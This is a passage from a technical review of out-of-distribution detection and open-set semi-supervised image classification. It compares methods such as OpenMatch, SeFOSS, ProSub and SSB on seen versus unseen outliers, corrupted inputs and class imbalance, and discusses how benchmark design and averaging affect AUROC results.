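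With 10% of the data, the Mahalanobis score beat softmax on only seven pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the matrix $\Sigma$, which takes many images to estimate well. The count overstates how general the reversal is, because the two scores differ by at most 0.2 points on all six pairs with house numbers as the known data. On the CIFAR pairs, the differences are large, but neither score is consistently better. LSUN and house numbers are both far outliers for CIFAR-100, yet the Mahalanobis score is 15 points worse than softmax on one and 26 points better on the other.

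OSSL models normally train with few labels, so the low-data results are more relevant. But those results don't carry over directly, because an OSSL model also learns from unlabelled images, including outliers.

### Outliers from the pool and outliers from elsewhere

An OSSL model can learn what the outliers in its pool look like, which may not help it detect other outliers. To test this, Wallin and colleagues divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet into 70 known classes, 70 outlier classes that appear in the pool and 60 that appear only in the test set. They used 50 labels per known class.

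| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, seen outliers | AUROC, unseen outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMatch | 56.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SeFOSS | 64.09 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ProSub | 66.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

ProSub is clearly the best at detecting seen outliers, but SeFOSS is best at detecting unseen ones. Wallin and colleagues think ProSub's losses on suspected outliers train the network to learn features that separate the known classes from those outliers in particular. They acknowledge that other methods may be preferable when detecting unseen outliers matters most.

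The 60 unseen classes might be easier or harder than the 70 seen ones, so a change in one method's AUROC doesn't measure the effect of exposure. Comparing methods helps, because all three were tested on the same classes. ProSub's AUROC fell by 0.09 while SeFOSS's rose by 0.06, and a difference in difficulty would probably have moved both in the same direction. But Wallin and colleagues report only one division of the classes and no measure of spread, so SeFOSS's 0.03 lead on unseen outliers is uncertain.

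Fan and colleagues report separate AUROCs for seen and unseen outliers in seven settings, with the unseen outliers taken from other datasets. The table below gives averages over three seeds for three of these settings. The seen-outlier AUROC for FixMatch on ImageNet-30 is calculated from the other two numbers in its row.

| Setting | Method | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
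| CIFAR-10, 6 known classes, 25 labels per class | FixMatch | 37.4 | 87.8 | 62.6 |
| | OpenMatch | 62.5 | 44.2 | 53.3 |
| | SSB | 99.4 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 known classes, 25 labels per class | FixMatch | 41.4 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| | OpenMatch | 74.9 | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| | SSB | 90.3 | 73.2 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 known classes, 5% of labels | FixMatch | 65.1 | 86.1 | 75.6 |
| | OpenMatch | 91.8 | 76.6 | 84.2 |
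| | SSB | 83.8 | 81.8 | 82.8 |

FixMatch does worse than chance at detecting the vehicles in its CIFAR-10 pool as outliers, but reaches 87.8% on outliers from other datasets. This is consistent with pseudo-labels causing the damage, since only images in the pool can get them.

SSB shows the opposite pattern, with AUROC 9 to 17 points higher on seen outliers than on unseen ones in the four CIFAR-100 settings. In their conclusion, Fan and colleagues call the gap "still very large" and say that the detector overfits.

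Their tests of individual components show where SSB's gains come from. These results are for CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class and a single data split:

| Version of SSB | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without projection heads | 44.1 | 82.8 |
| Without pseudo-negative mining | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Mining with weak distortions | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Full method, mining with strong distortions | 99.2 | 90.4 |

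The separate heads raise AUROC by 55 points on seen outliers but by less than 8 on unseen ones. Pseudo-negative mining adds more than 9 points on seen outliers and almost nothing on unseen ones. Mining with weak distortions slightly improves detection of seen outliers but makes detection of unseen ones much worse, so an evaluation on vehicles alone would show an improvement.

The problem extends beyond unlabelled pools to outlier exposure, in which a researcher deliberately trains a classifier on a chosen set of outliers. *BackMix* (2025) tried outlier sets including textures, scenes and flowers, and found that performance depended strongly on which set was used.

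One way to reduce this dependence is to supply artificial outliers in many directions. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *FedBARE*, do this for federated learning, where the unlabelled images stay on separate devices and a central server holds the labels. Real negative examples for a one-vs-all detector come only from the other known classes, so they cover only some directions in feature space. FedBARE adds artificial negatives in random directions around the class mean, at a Mahalanobis distance of

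$$r_k=\min_{j\ne k} d_M(\mu_k,\mu_j)+\sqrt d$$

The first term is the distance to the nearest other class mean, and $\sqrt d$ is the typical spread of a class in $d$ dimensions. These negatives don't depend on which outliers are in the pool, although the detector also trains on pool images through a consistency loss.

### How an average can decide the winner

Fan and colleagues use the average of seen and unseen AUROC as their main measure. On the CIFAR-100 setting in the table, SSB leads FixMatch by 25 points on this average, but the lead is 49 points on seen outliers and less than 2 on unseen ones. The average is therefore little help in predicting how SSB would handle a new kind of outlier.

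Any such average describes a particular mixture of outliers. If a share $w_j$ of the outliers comes from group $j$, the AUROC for the whole mixture is exactly

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mix}}=\sum_j w_j\,\text{AUROC}_j$$

because every pair in the calculation contains one outlier, and that outlier belongs to one group. Fan and colleagues give seen outliers a weight of one half. On ImageNet-30, the other half covers six datasets. With those weights, OpenMatch has the highest average of all nine methods they compare, although it has the lowest AUROC on unseen outliers.

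If all seven groups counted equally, and the unseen figure is a plain average over its six datasets, OpenMatch would score 78.8%, SSB 82.1% and FixMatch 83.1%, which reverses the order of the three. Neither set of weights is more correct in general. Pooling all the test images would give another result, because large datasets would count for more.

Reporting the results separately avoids the problem, because readers can apply their own weights. Someone who expects 90% of future outliers to resemble those in the pool can use weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On ImageNet-30, OpenMatch would then score 90.3% and FixMatch 67.2%. With the weights reversed, FixMatch would lead, with 84.0% to OpenMatch's 78.1%.

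### OpenMatch on different outliers

Saito and colleagues tested OpenMatch on several unseen datasets as well as on the outlier classes in its pool. For comparison, they trained a supervised model on all the labels of the known classes, without any outliers. These are the AUROCs for the six CIFAR-10 animals, where OpenMatch had 100 labels per class:

| Outliers | In OpenMatch's pool? | Supervised (%) | OpenMatch (%) | Difference |
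|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vehicles | Yes | 89.4 | 99.7 | +10.3 |
| ImageNet | No | 90.8 | 98.7 | +7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 90.4 | 95.8 | +5.4 |
| LSUN | No | 89.5 | 92.7 | +3.2 |

These four groups were about equally hard for the supervised model, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why OpenMatch does better on some than on others. Its advantage is largest on the vehicles in its training data and smallest on LSUN's scenes. ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which both contain some vehicles, are in between. On house numbers, OpenMatch's reported average over the unseen datasets implies an AUROC of about 92.8%, below the supervised model's 95.6%.

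This suggests that what OpenMatch learns from vehicles carries over best to similar outliers. However, the two models also differ in their training losses and number of labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure.

On ImageNet-30, the benefit carried over less well. OpenMatch scored 96.3% on the outlier classes in its pool, ahead of the supervised model's 92.8%. On photographs of flowers, it scored 80.8%, compared with 88.2% for the supervised model and 81.9% for FixMatch. Across all six unseen datasets, OpenMatch averaged about 87% and the supervised model 91.3%.

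Changing the outliers in the pool can cause a more severe failure. In the SeFOSS experiments, Wallin and colleagues trained OpenMatch with 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels and different outliers in the pool, and tested each model on the same kind of outlier. Its AUROC was 0.93 with CIFAR-100 images but 0.68 ± 0.40 with random noise. SeFOSS scored 0.90 with CIFAR-100 and 1.00 with noise, so the ranking of the two methods reversed. OpenMatch's accuracy with noise was 94.07% and varied by only 0.08 points between runs, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure in outlier detection.

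The noise was a seen outlier, so a lack of exposure can't explain the failure. One possible cause is the OpenMatch loss that pushes each detector towards a definite "in" or "out". The network probably represents all noise images similarly, so if the detectors initially favour "in" for one of them, the loss may push nearly all the noise images towards "in". That would explain why results vary so much between runs, although Wallin and colleagues didn't test it.

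Results for seen outliers also vary a lot between more ordinary splits. In the ProSub comparison, Wallin and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Method | ImageNet-30, 20 known and 10 outlier classes | ImageNet subset, 50 and 50 | Tiny ImageNet, 100 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| MTCF | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| SeFOSS | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| ProSub | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

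On ImageNet-30, the three OSSL methods are within 0.04 of one another and far ahead of the labels-only model. On Tiny ImageNet, SeFOSS and MTCF are no better than that model. The splits differ in image size, number of classes and labels per class, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters most.

### Why the choice of outliers matters so much

The most familiar reason is that some outliers are semantically closer to the inliers than others. For example, a wolf is harder to tell from a dog than a house number is. Saito and colleagues describe difficulty with outliers that resemble inliers as a limitation of OpenMatch and of outlier detection in general.

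Far outliers aren't always easier to detect, though. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Tajwar and colleagues trained on all the data, the softmax score had an AUROC of 86.7% against CIFAR-100 but only 74.3% against celebrity faces, although none of the CIFAR-10 classes is a person. As in the first toy dataset, an outlier can be far from every known class and still be on the side of a decision boundary where the classifier is confident.

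Differences in image preparation can also make detection look better than it is. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so researchers shrink LSUN and ImageNet photographs to match. Some resizing methods leave jagged edges or other traces that CIFAR images lack. A detector could use these traces to separate the datasets without recognising anything unfamiliar in the scene. It would then do worse on outliers prepared the same way as the known images.

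The results for ODIN, an extension of the softmax score, suggest that small pixel differences can affect detection. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and changes every pixel slightly to raise the top probability. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, tuning the temperature and the size of the pixel change raised AUROC from 81.2% to 96.2% on house numbers and from 84.7% to 91.5% on LSUN. The tuning made no difference on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. Resizing alone can't explain the gains, since the STL-10 images were also resized.

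Datasets can also share classes, which causes another problem. Tajwar and colleagues did not pair CIFAR-10 with STL-10, because the two share nine of their ten classes, or CIFAR-100 with celebrity faces, because CIFAR-100 has classes of people. They kept Tiny ImageNet despite some very similar classes, partly because earlier papers had used it.

If a share $c$ of the supposed outliers really belongs to known classes, a detector that judges images by their content should score them like inliers. Its measured AUROC is then

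$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}+\frac{c}{2}$$

With 10% contamination, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.905. A second detector that relies on traces of resizing might have an AUROC of 0.93. It also flags the mislabelled images, because they went through the same resizing, so its score stays at 0.93. It therefore ranks first on the contaminated benchmark, although it is worse at detecting genuine outliers.

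CIFAR-100 contains buses, pickup trucks and trains, so it isn't entirely new to a model whose unlabeled pool included cars and trucks. AUROC on CIFAR-100 will therefore probably overstate how well the model's detection carries over to unfamiliar kinds of outliers.

Finally, a detector's best settings depend on the outliers. With 10% of CIFAR-10 as training data, ODIN's best pixel change was 0.0005 against CIFAR-100 and 0.05 against house numbers. Tuning raised its AUROC on house numbers from 55.5% to 93.5%. Tajwar and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest AUROC on the same outliers they used for testing, so the tuned results are what ODIN could achieve if a user already knew which outliers to expect.

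OSSL methods have similar settings. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, Wallin and colleagues found that lowering ProSub's weight on self-supervision from 15 to 5 cut AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86. In this test, a user could have found the right weight from validation accuracy on the known classes, without labelled outliers.

Results on seen outliers can also be a poor guide to which settings work best on unseen ones. Fan and colleagues varied the width of SSB's projection heads from 128 to 2,048 units. AUROC on seen outliers stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%, but on unseen outliers it ranged from 83.0% to 90.4%. They chose 1,024 units because that gave the best accuracy and detection. If they based the choice on these test results, they used the unseen outliers for tuning, though not for training, and the 90.4% is probably somewhat optimistic.

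### What a transfer test should hold out

How much unseen outliers matter depends on where future images will come from. Wallin and colleagues regard detection of seen outliers as a core measure for OSSL, because unknown classes in the training pool are likely to appear again in use. That is reasonable if the pool is a sample of the same stream of images the model will later classify, but less convincing if the pool comes from the web and the model is used in a new place. Fan and colleagues consider unseen outliers the more important case.

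A test of transfer should keep some outlier classes out of the pool entirely. Taking them from the same dataset as the seen outliers, as in the Tiny ImageNet test, removes differences in resizing and image source. To separate exposure from difficulty, researchers should also swap the groups. With the CIFAR-10 animals as known classes, they could train one model with cars and trucks in the pool and another with airplanes and ships, and test both on all four. The effect of exposure to group $B$ rather than group $C$ is

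$$\Delta_B=\text{AUROC}(B\mid B\text{ in the pool})-\text{AUROC}(B\mid C\text{ in the pool})$$

Both terms use the same test images, so class difficulty cancels out. The two pools should be the same size, and each version needs runs with several seeds.

Researchers should also test on outliers from other datasets and report results for near and far ones separately. These tests take little extra compute because the model doesn't need retraining. Researchers should remove outlier classes that overlap with the known classes or with the pool, and resize and compress known images and outliers in the same way.

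Researchers should choose settings and checkpoints without using the held-out outliers. A stricter test would be to fix the settings on one split and then train on a new one with different known classes as well as different outliers. This would show whether someone with a new dataset could use the method as published.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026), a benchmark from a neighbouring field, includes part of this design. In one test, a detector trains with labels for some examples of one anomaly class. The test set mixes that known class with unknown anomalies in varying proportions. For a fixed detector, the mixture formula implies that AUROC changes linearly with the share of unknown anomalies, apart from sampling error, so its AUROC for any mixture can be calculated from its values on the known and unknown groups.

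## What happens when known classes look different at test time

Suppose "dog" is a known class and the model receives a blurred photograph of a dog. A detector meant to find new classes would be wrong to flag the photograph, but one meant to flag images that the classifier is likely to get wrong may be right to do so.

This choice determines which images count as positives, so it can change AUROC even when every score stays the same. Take five test images:

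| Image | Predicted class | OOD score | New class? | Error? | Altered or new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | Dog | 0.1 | No | No | No |
| Sharp dog | Dog | 0.5 | No | No | No |
| Blurred dog | Dog | 0.4 | No | No | Yes |
| Blurred dog | Cat | 0.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Truck | Cat | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If only new classes count as positive, the truck scores higher than three of the four dogs, so AUROC is 0.75. If errors count as positive, the truck and the misclassified dog both score higher than the other three images, so AUROC is 1. If anything unlike the training images counts as positive, five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. A standard benchmark would leave out the blurred dogs, which would give an AUROC of 1.

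Researchers haven't settled on one definition of an outlier. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts altered images of known classes as outliers to detect. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, counts images in a changed visual style as outliers in one test and as inliers in another.

### Should a detector flag the blurred dog?

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that a detector shouldn't flag an image of a known class just because it looks different. A person sorting photographs of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog something unknown. Systems often withhold an answer when they flag an image, so flagging the dog discards a classification that may be correct. Flagging only new classes also suits someone who collects flagged images to add classes to the model.

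The argument for flagging known classes that look different is that users need to know when an answer is unreliable, whatever the cause. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day and will probably perform worse on cars at night. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise argues that detectors should catch altered inputs because a network's results on them can be unreliable.

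The OpenOOD results partly support both sides. A ResNet-50 classified 76.18% of 45,000 ordinary ImageNet test images correctly, but only 54.35% after about 50,000 altered images were added. This implies that it classified roughly 35% of the altered images correctly. Accepting all of them would give users the wrong class for about two thirds of them, while flagging them all would discard around 17,000 correct answers.

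In principle, one ranking can serve both new-class detection and error detection. If every outlier scores above every misclassified inlier, and every misclassified inlier scores above every correctly classified one, AUROC is 1 on both tests, and only the threshold has to differ. However, flagging altered images regardless of whether they are classified correctly conflicts with error detection, because it requires a correctly classified blurred photo of a dog to score above a misclassified sharp one.

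### Detectors often react more to style than to new classes

Wang and colleagues tested new classes and altered images separately. For new classes they used the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which includes the easy and hard ImageNet sets from the study by Vaze and colleagues. For altered images they used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather and other corruptions, and ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as drawings and sculptures. Here the altered images are the positives, and the figures are AUROCs for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs:

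| Score | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | New classes, easy (%) | New classes, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 64.63 | 80.53 | 80.16 | 75.01 |
| Largest logit | 67.92 | 86.71 | 80.28 | 75.05 |
| Energy | 68.05 | 87.04 | 79.76 | 74.96 |

Switching from softmax to the largest logit adds 3.3 points on ImageNet-C and 6.2 on ImageNet-R, but only about 0.1 on new classes. This helps someone who wants to detect changes in appearance but is a drawback for someone who wants to find new classes, because the detector now reacts more strongly to a drawing of a dog but hardly more to an unfamiliar object.

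Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, examined the same problem with altered images as inliers. They collected 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the same source as ImageNet to limit the effect of differences in image style. They spent 26 hours checking classes and images by hand, partly to remove hidden examples of known classes. The table shows average AUROCs over 13 networks. In error detection, the positives are all new-class images and the known-class images that the network misclassified.

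| Detector | Ordinary inliers: new class / error (%) | ImageNet-C inliers: new class / error (%) | ImageNet-R inliers: new class / error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8 / 86.9 | 55.5 / 80.8 | 48.0 / 76.1 |
| Largest logit | 80.5 / 84.1 | 52.3 / 76.9 | 40.4 / 68.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 / 83.1 | 51.5 / 75.5 | 38.9 / 66.4 |
| ViM | 79.8 / 82.5 | 46.4 / 70.7 | 35.9 / 67.1 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features depart from the main directions in the training features. With ImageNet-R images as inliers, all four detectors fall below chance at finding new classes. Softmax does best in every error test. But the two kinds of AUROC have different positives, so the rise from 55.5% to 80.8% doesn't mean the detector improved.

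The largest logit beats softmax by 0.7 points at finding new classes among ordinary images, but trails it by 2.8 points at finding errors. Yang and colleagues traced both differences to misclassified inliers. The two scores rank new-class images almost identically, but the largest logit rates misclassified inliers as more familiar than softmax does. This helps in a new-class test, where misclassified inliers count as negatives, but hurts in an error test, where they count as positives.

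Some scores are sensitive to zooming, as one photograph of an ostrich illustrates. Before Yang and colleagues zoomed in on it, the photograph scored as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class images under both the softmax score and ViM. Afterwards, that figure fell to 95.3% under the softmax score and 61.6% under ViM, although the classifier was still 98% confident that the image showed an ostrich.

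Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from training. When Yang and colleagues used networks with random weights, which have no known classes, detectors tended to classify blurred images as outliers and noisy ones as inliers. Detection of new-class images stayed near chance.

### How far AUROC falls in full-spectrum tests

A full-spectrum test adds altered images of known classes to the inliers and leaves the outliers unchanged. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues add a sample of 10,000 ImageNet-C images, all 30,000 ImageNet-R images and the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers collected later by a procedure similar to ImageNet's. On near outliers, the softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other methods also lost more than 10 points. MOS, which first sorts classes into broad groups, trailed softmax on the standard test with 72.85% but led it on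 the full-spectrum test with 66.17%.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives full-spectrum results for more than 20 methods, averaged over five near and far outlier datasets. Its own method, RAS, shifts an image's features towards the average profile of the known data before calculating energy. For the other methods below except energy, the standard results are averages calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures.

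| Method | Standard AUROC (%) | Full-spectrum AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.5 | 67.7 |
| Energy | 84.0 | 66.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.5 | 66.3 |
| ViM | 84.4 | 69.1 |
| RAS | 86.6 | 70.3 |
| ReAct | 87.2 | 73.6 |
| GradNorm | 83.3 | 75.2 |

GradNorm scores an image by the size of a gradient. Energy was slightly ahead of it when known classes looked as they did in training, but more than eight points behind in the full-spectrum evaluation, which adds known-class images that look different. The best full-spectrum result was 76.25%, from ASH, a method that removes many of the network's activations.

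The size of the fall depends partly on the share of inliers that are altered, because the mixture formula for outliers also applies to groups of inliers. On ImageNet, altered images make up about 53% of the inliers, which implies that energy's AUROC on altered images alone is only about 51%. On ImageNet-200, a version with 200 classes, energy's AUROC falls much further, from 87.51% to 58.96%. All of ImageNet-R belongs to those 200 classes, so altered images make up roughly four fifths of the inliers there, and the implied AUROC on them alone is again about 51%. The larger fall therefore seems to come from the larger share of altered images, although the two tests also use different networks.

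Reporting a separate result for each kind of alteration would avoid this problem, and detectors do respond differently to different kinds. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested how well OOD detectors pick out altered images of known classes. On ImageNet-V2, most had an AUROC between 54% and 59%, so they barely separated these images from ordinary ones. On a more strongly shifted dataset, ViM and two distance-based scores reached 85% to 87%. When an alteration barely changes a detector's scores, the detector is poor at flagging the altered images, but the alteration also does little harm to new-class detection.

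Training on distorted images can help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AugMix raised full-spectrum AUROC on near outliers from 60.79% to 63.14% with softmax, and from 61.21% to 69.66% with SHE, which compares an image's features with a typical pattern for each class. RandAugment, one of the recipes that FixMatch uses for its strong views, gave smaller gains of 0.6 and 3.2 points, but it lowered SHE's AUROC on far outliers from 83.04% to 76.68%. The networks were fully supervised, so these results are only a rough guide to the effect of FixMatch's distortions.

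### When the outliers change too

Full-spectrum tests alter only the known classes, but a change such as nightfall darkens images of both known and unknown classes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (*Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, 2026) therefore applied the same corruption to inliers and outliers. They used 15 corruptions at the highest severity, with ImageNet as the known data and five outlier datasets.

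| Method | Clean AUROC (%) | Corrupted AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.94 | 72.81 |
| Energy | 85.52 | 76.15 |
| ODIN | 81.86 | 80.01 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 91.03 | 50.69 |
| ViM | 87.60 | 30.28 |
| DART | 96.13 | 89.05 |

ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance compare each image with statistics of the clean training data. Those statistics no longer describe the inliers well once every test image is corrupted. ViM then usually ranks a corrupted inlier as more unusual than a corrupted outlier.

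DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, updates its reference points during the test. It keeps a running average $p_{\text{in}}$ of the features of suspected inliers and another, $p_{\text{out}}$, for suspected outliers. With the sign reversed so that high scores suggest outliers, its score for an image with features $f$ is

$$s_{\text{DART}}(x)=\frac{\lVert f-p_{\text{in}}\rVert}{\lVert f-p_{\text{in}}\rVert+\lVert f-p_{\text{out}}\rVert}$$

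DART first uses Otsu's method to divide a batch of test images by softmax score, then updates the two averages with each new batch. It calculates this score at several layers of the network and averages the results, because blur and noise affect different layers.

DART has an advantage over most of the other methods because it learns from unlabelled test images, including outliers. In the main tests, half of every batch consisted of outliers from a single dataset. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five outlier datasets, DART's AUROC fell to 68.08% on a different network. They report that it can still work when outliers make up only 1% of images, provided the early averages are good. On corrupted CIFAR-100, DART scored 77.69%, lower than the 83.56% for OODD, another method that adapts during the test.

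### What OSSL papers test

The papers that introduced OpenMatch, SeFOSS, ProSub and SSB use unaltered known-class test images from the same dataset as their training images. Wallin and colleagues state that the training and test outliers for SeFOSS also follow the same distribution. The AUROCs in all four papers are therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat a blurred photo of a known class, such as a dog.

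FixMatch trains a model to give a distorted dog the same class as an undistorted one, which could help the detector accept blurred dogs as a known class. But if the outliers in the unlabelled pool come from another dataset, the detector might learn to recognise them by sharpness or colour, and so flag a blurred dog as an outlier too.

Testing this would take little compute, because CIFAR-10-C is a corrupted copy of the CIFAR-10 test images and researchers could use it without retraining their models. On the animals-and-vehicles split, they could report AUROC for all four pairings of clean or corrupted animals with clean or corrupted vehicles. They could also report accuracy on the corrupted animals and an AUROC for detecting errors.

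Guo and colleagues describe a benchmark that covers more kinds of change, but puts them in the unlabelled training data. The level of inconsistency, $t$, runs from 0 to 1. The benchmark creates unknown classes by discarding the labelled data for randomly chosen classes. It changes the features by converting images to greyscale, cutting texts short or hiding values in tables. It changes the distribution by drawing labelled and unlabelled images or texts from different sources. For tables, it selects examples by their distance from the centre of their class.

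The benchmark plots accuracy against $t$ and reports the area under that curve:

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1\text{Acc}(t)\,dt$$

This AUC is unrelated to AUROC. A method with 70% accuracy at every level gets an AUC of 0.70, and so does one whose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50%. The benchmark also reports the worst accuracy at any level, which distinguishes the two methods (70% and 50%). All of the benchmark's measures are based on accuracy, so none of them measures outlier detection.

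### When some known classes become rare

The balance between known classes can also change, which affects AUROC because some classes are easier to tell from outliers than others. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 when the inliers are cats and 0.98 for each of the other five animals. With equal numbers of each animal, the overall AUROC is 0.95. If half the animals are cats, it drops to 0.89, although the detector hasn't changed.

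*Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (October 2026) studies class imbalance in the unlabelled training pool, which includes unknown classes. The labelled set has the same number of images in every class. In the paper's component tests, the largest class in the pool has 100 times as many images as the smallest. For CIFAR-10, the pool contains the ten known classes and ten unknown classes from ImageNet.

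Two things go wrong in this setting. Common classes spread through the feature space and squeeze the rare ones together, so their boundaries overlap. The classifier also gives outliers confident pseudo-labels. The proposed method pushes the known classes apart around a central point, the hub, and pulls suspected outliers towards it. To find them, it estimates how much evidence $e_k$ an image provides for each class and calculates its uncertainty:

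$$u=\frac{K}{K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k}$$

An image with no evidence for any class has an uncertainty of 1. With ten classes and total evidence of 90, the uncertainty is 0.1. The method treats the most uncertain 10% of images in each batch as suspected outliers, and these could include unusual images from rare known classes.

With ten labels per class on CIFAR-10, the method reached 71.55% accuracy, compared with 51.33% for CaliMatch, averaged over three seeds. With four labels per class, arranging the known classes around the hub raised accuracy on the rare classes from 33% to 64%. The part that handles outliers raised pseudo-label accuracy from 47% to 60%.

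The method's advantage over simpler methods is less certain. In pairwise t-tests, it was significantly more accurate than the six OSSL methods in 46 of 60 comparisons. Against FixMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch, which are not designed to handle unknown classes, it was significantly better in only 8 of 30 comparisons and never significantly worse. With only three seeds, the tests could have missed real differences in many of the ties. Reporting AUROC separately for common and rare classes would show whether the detector mistakes rare known classes for outliers.
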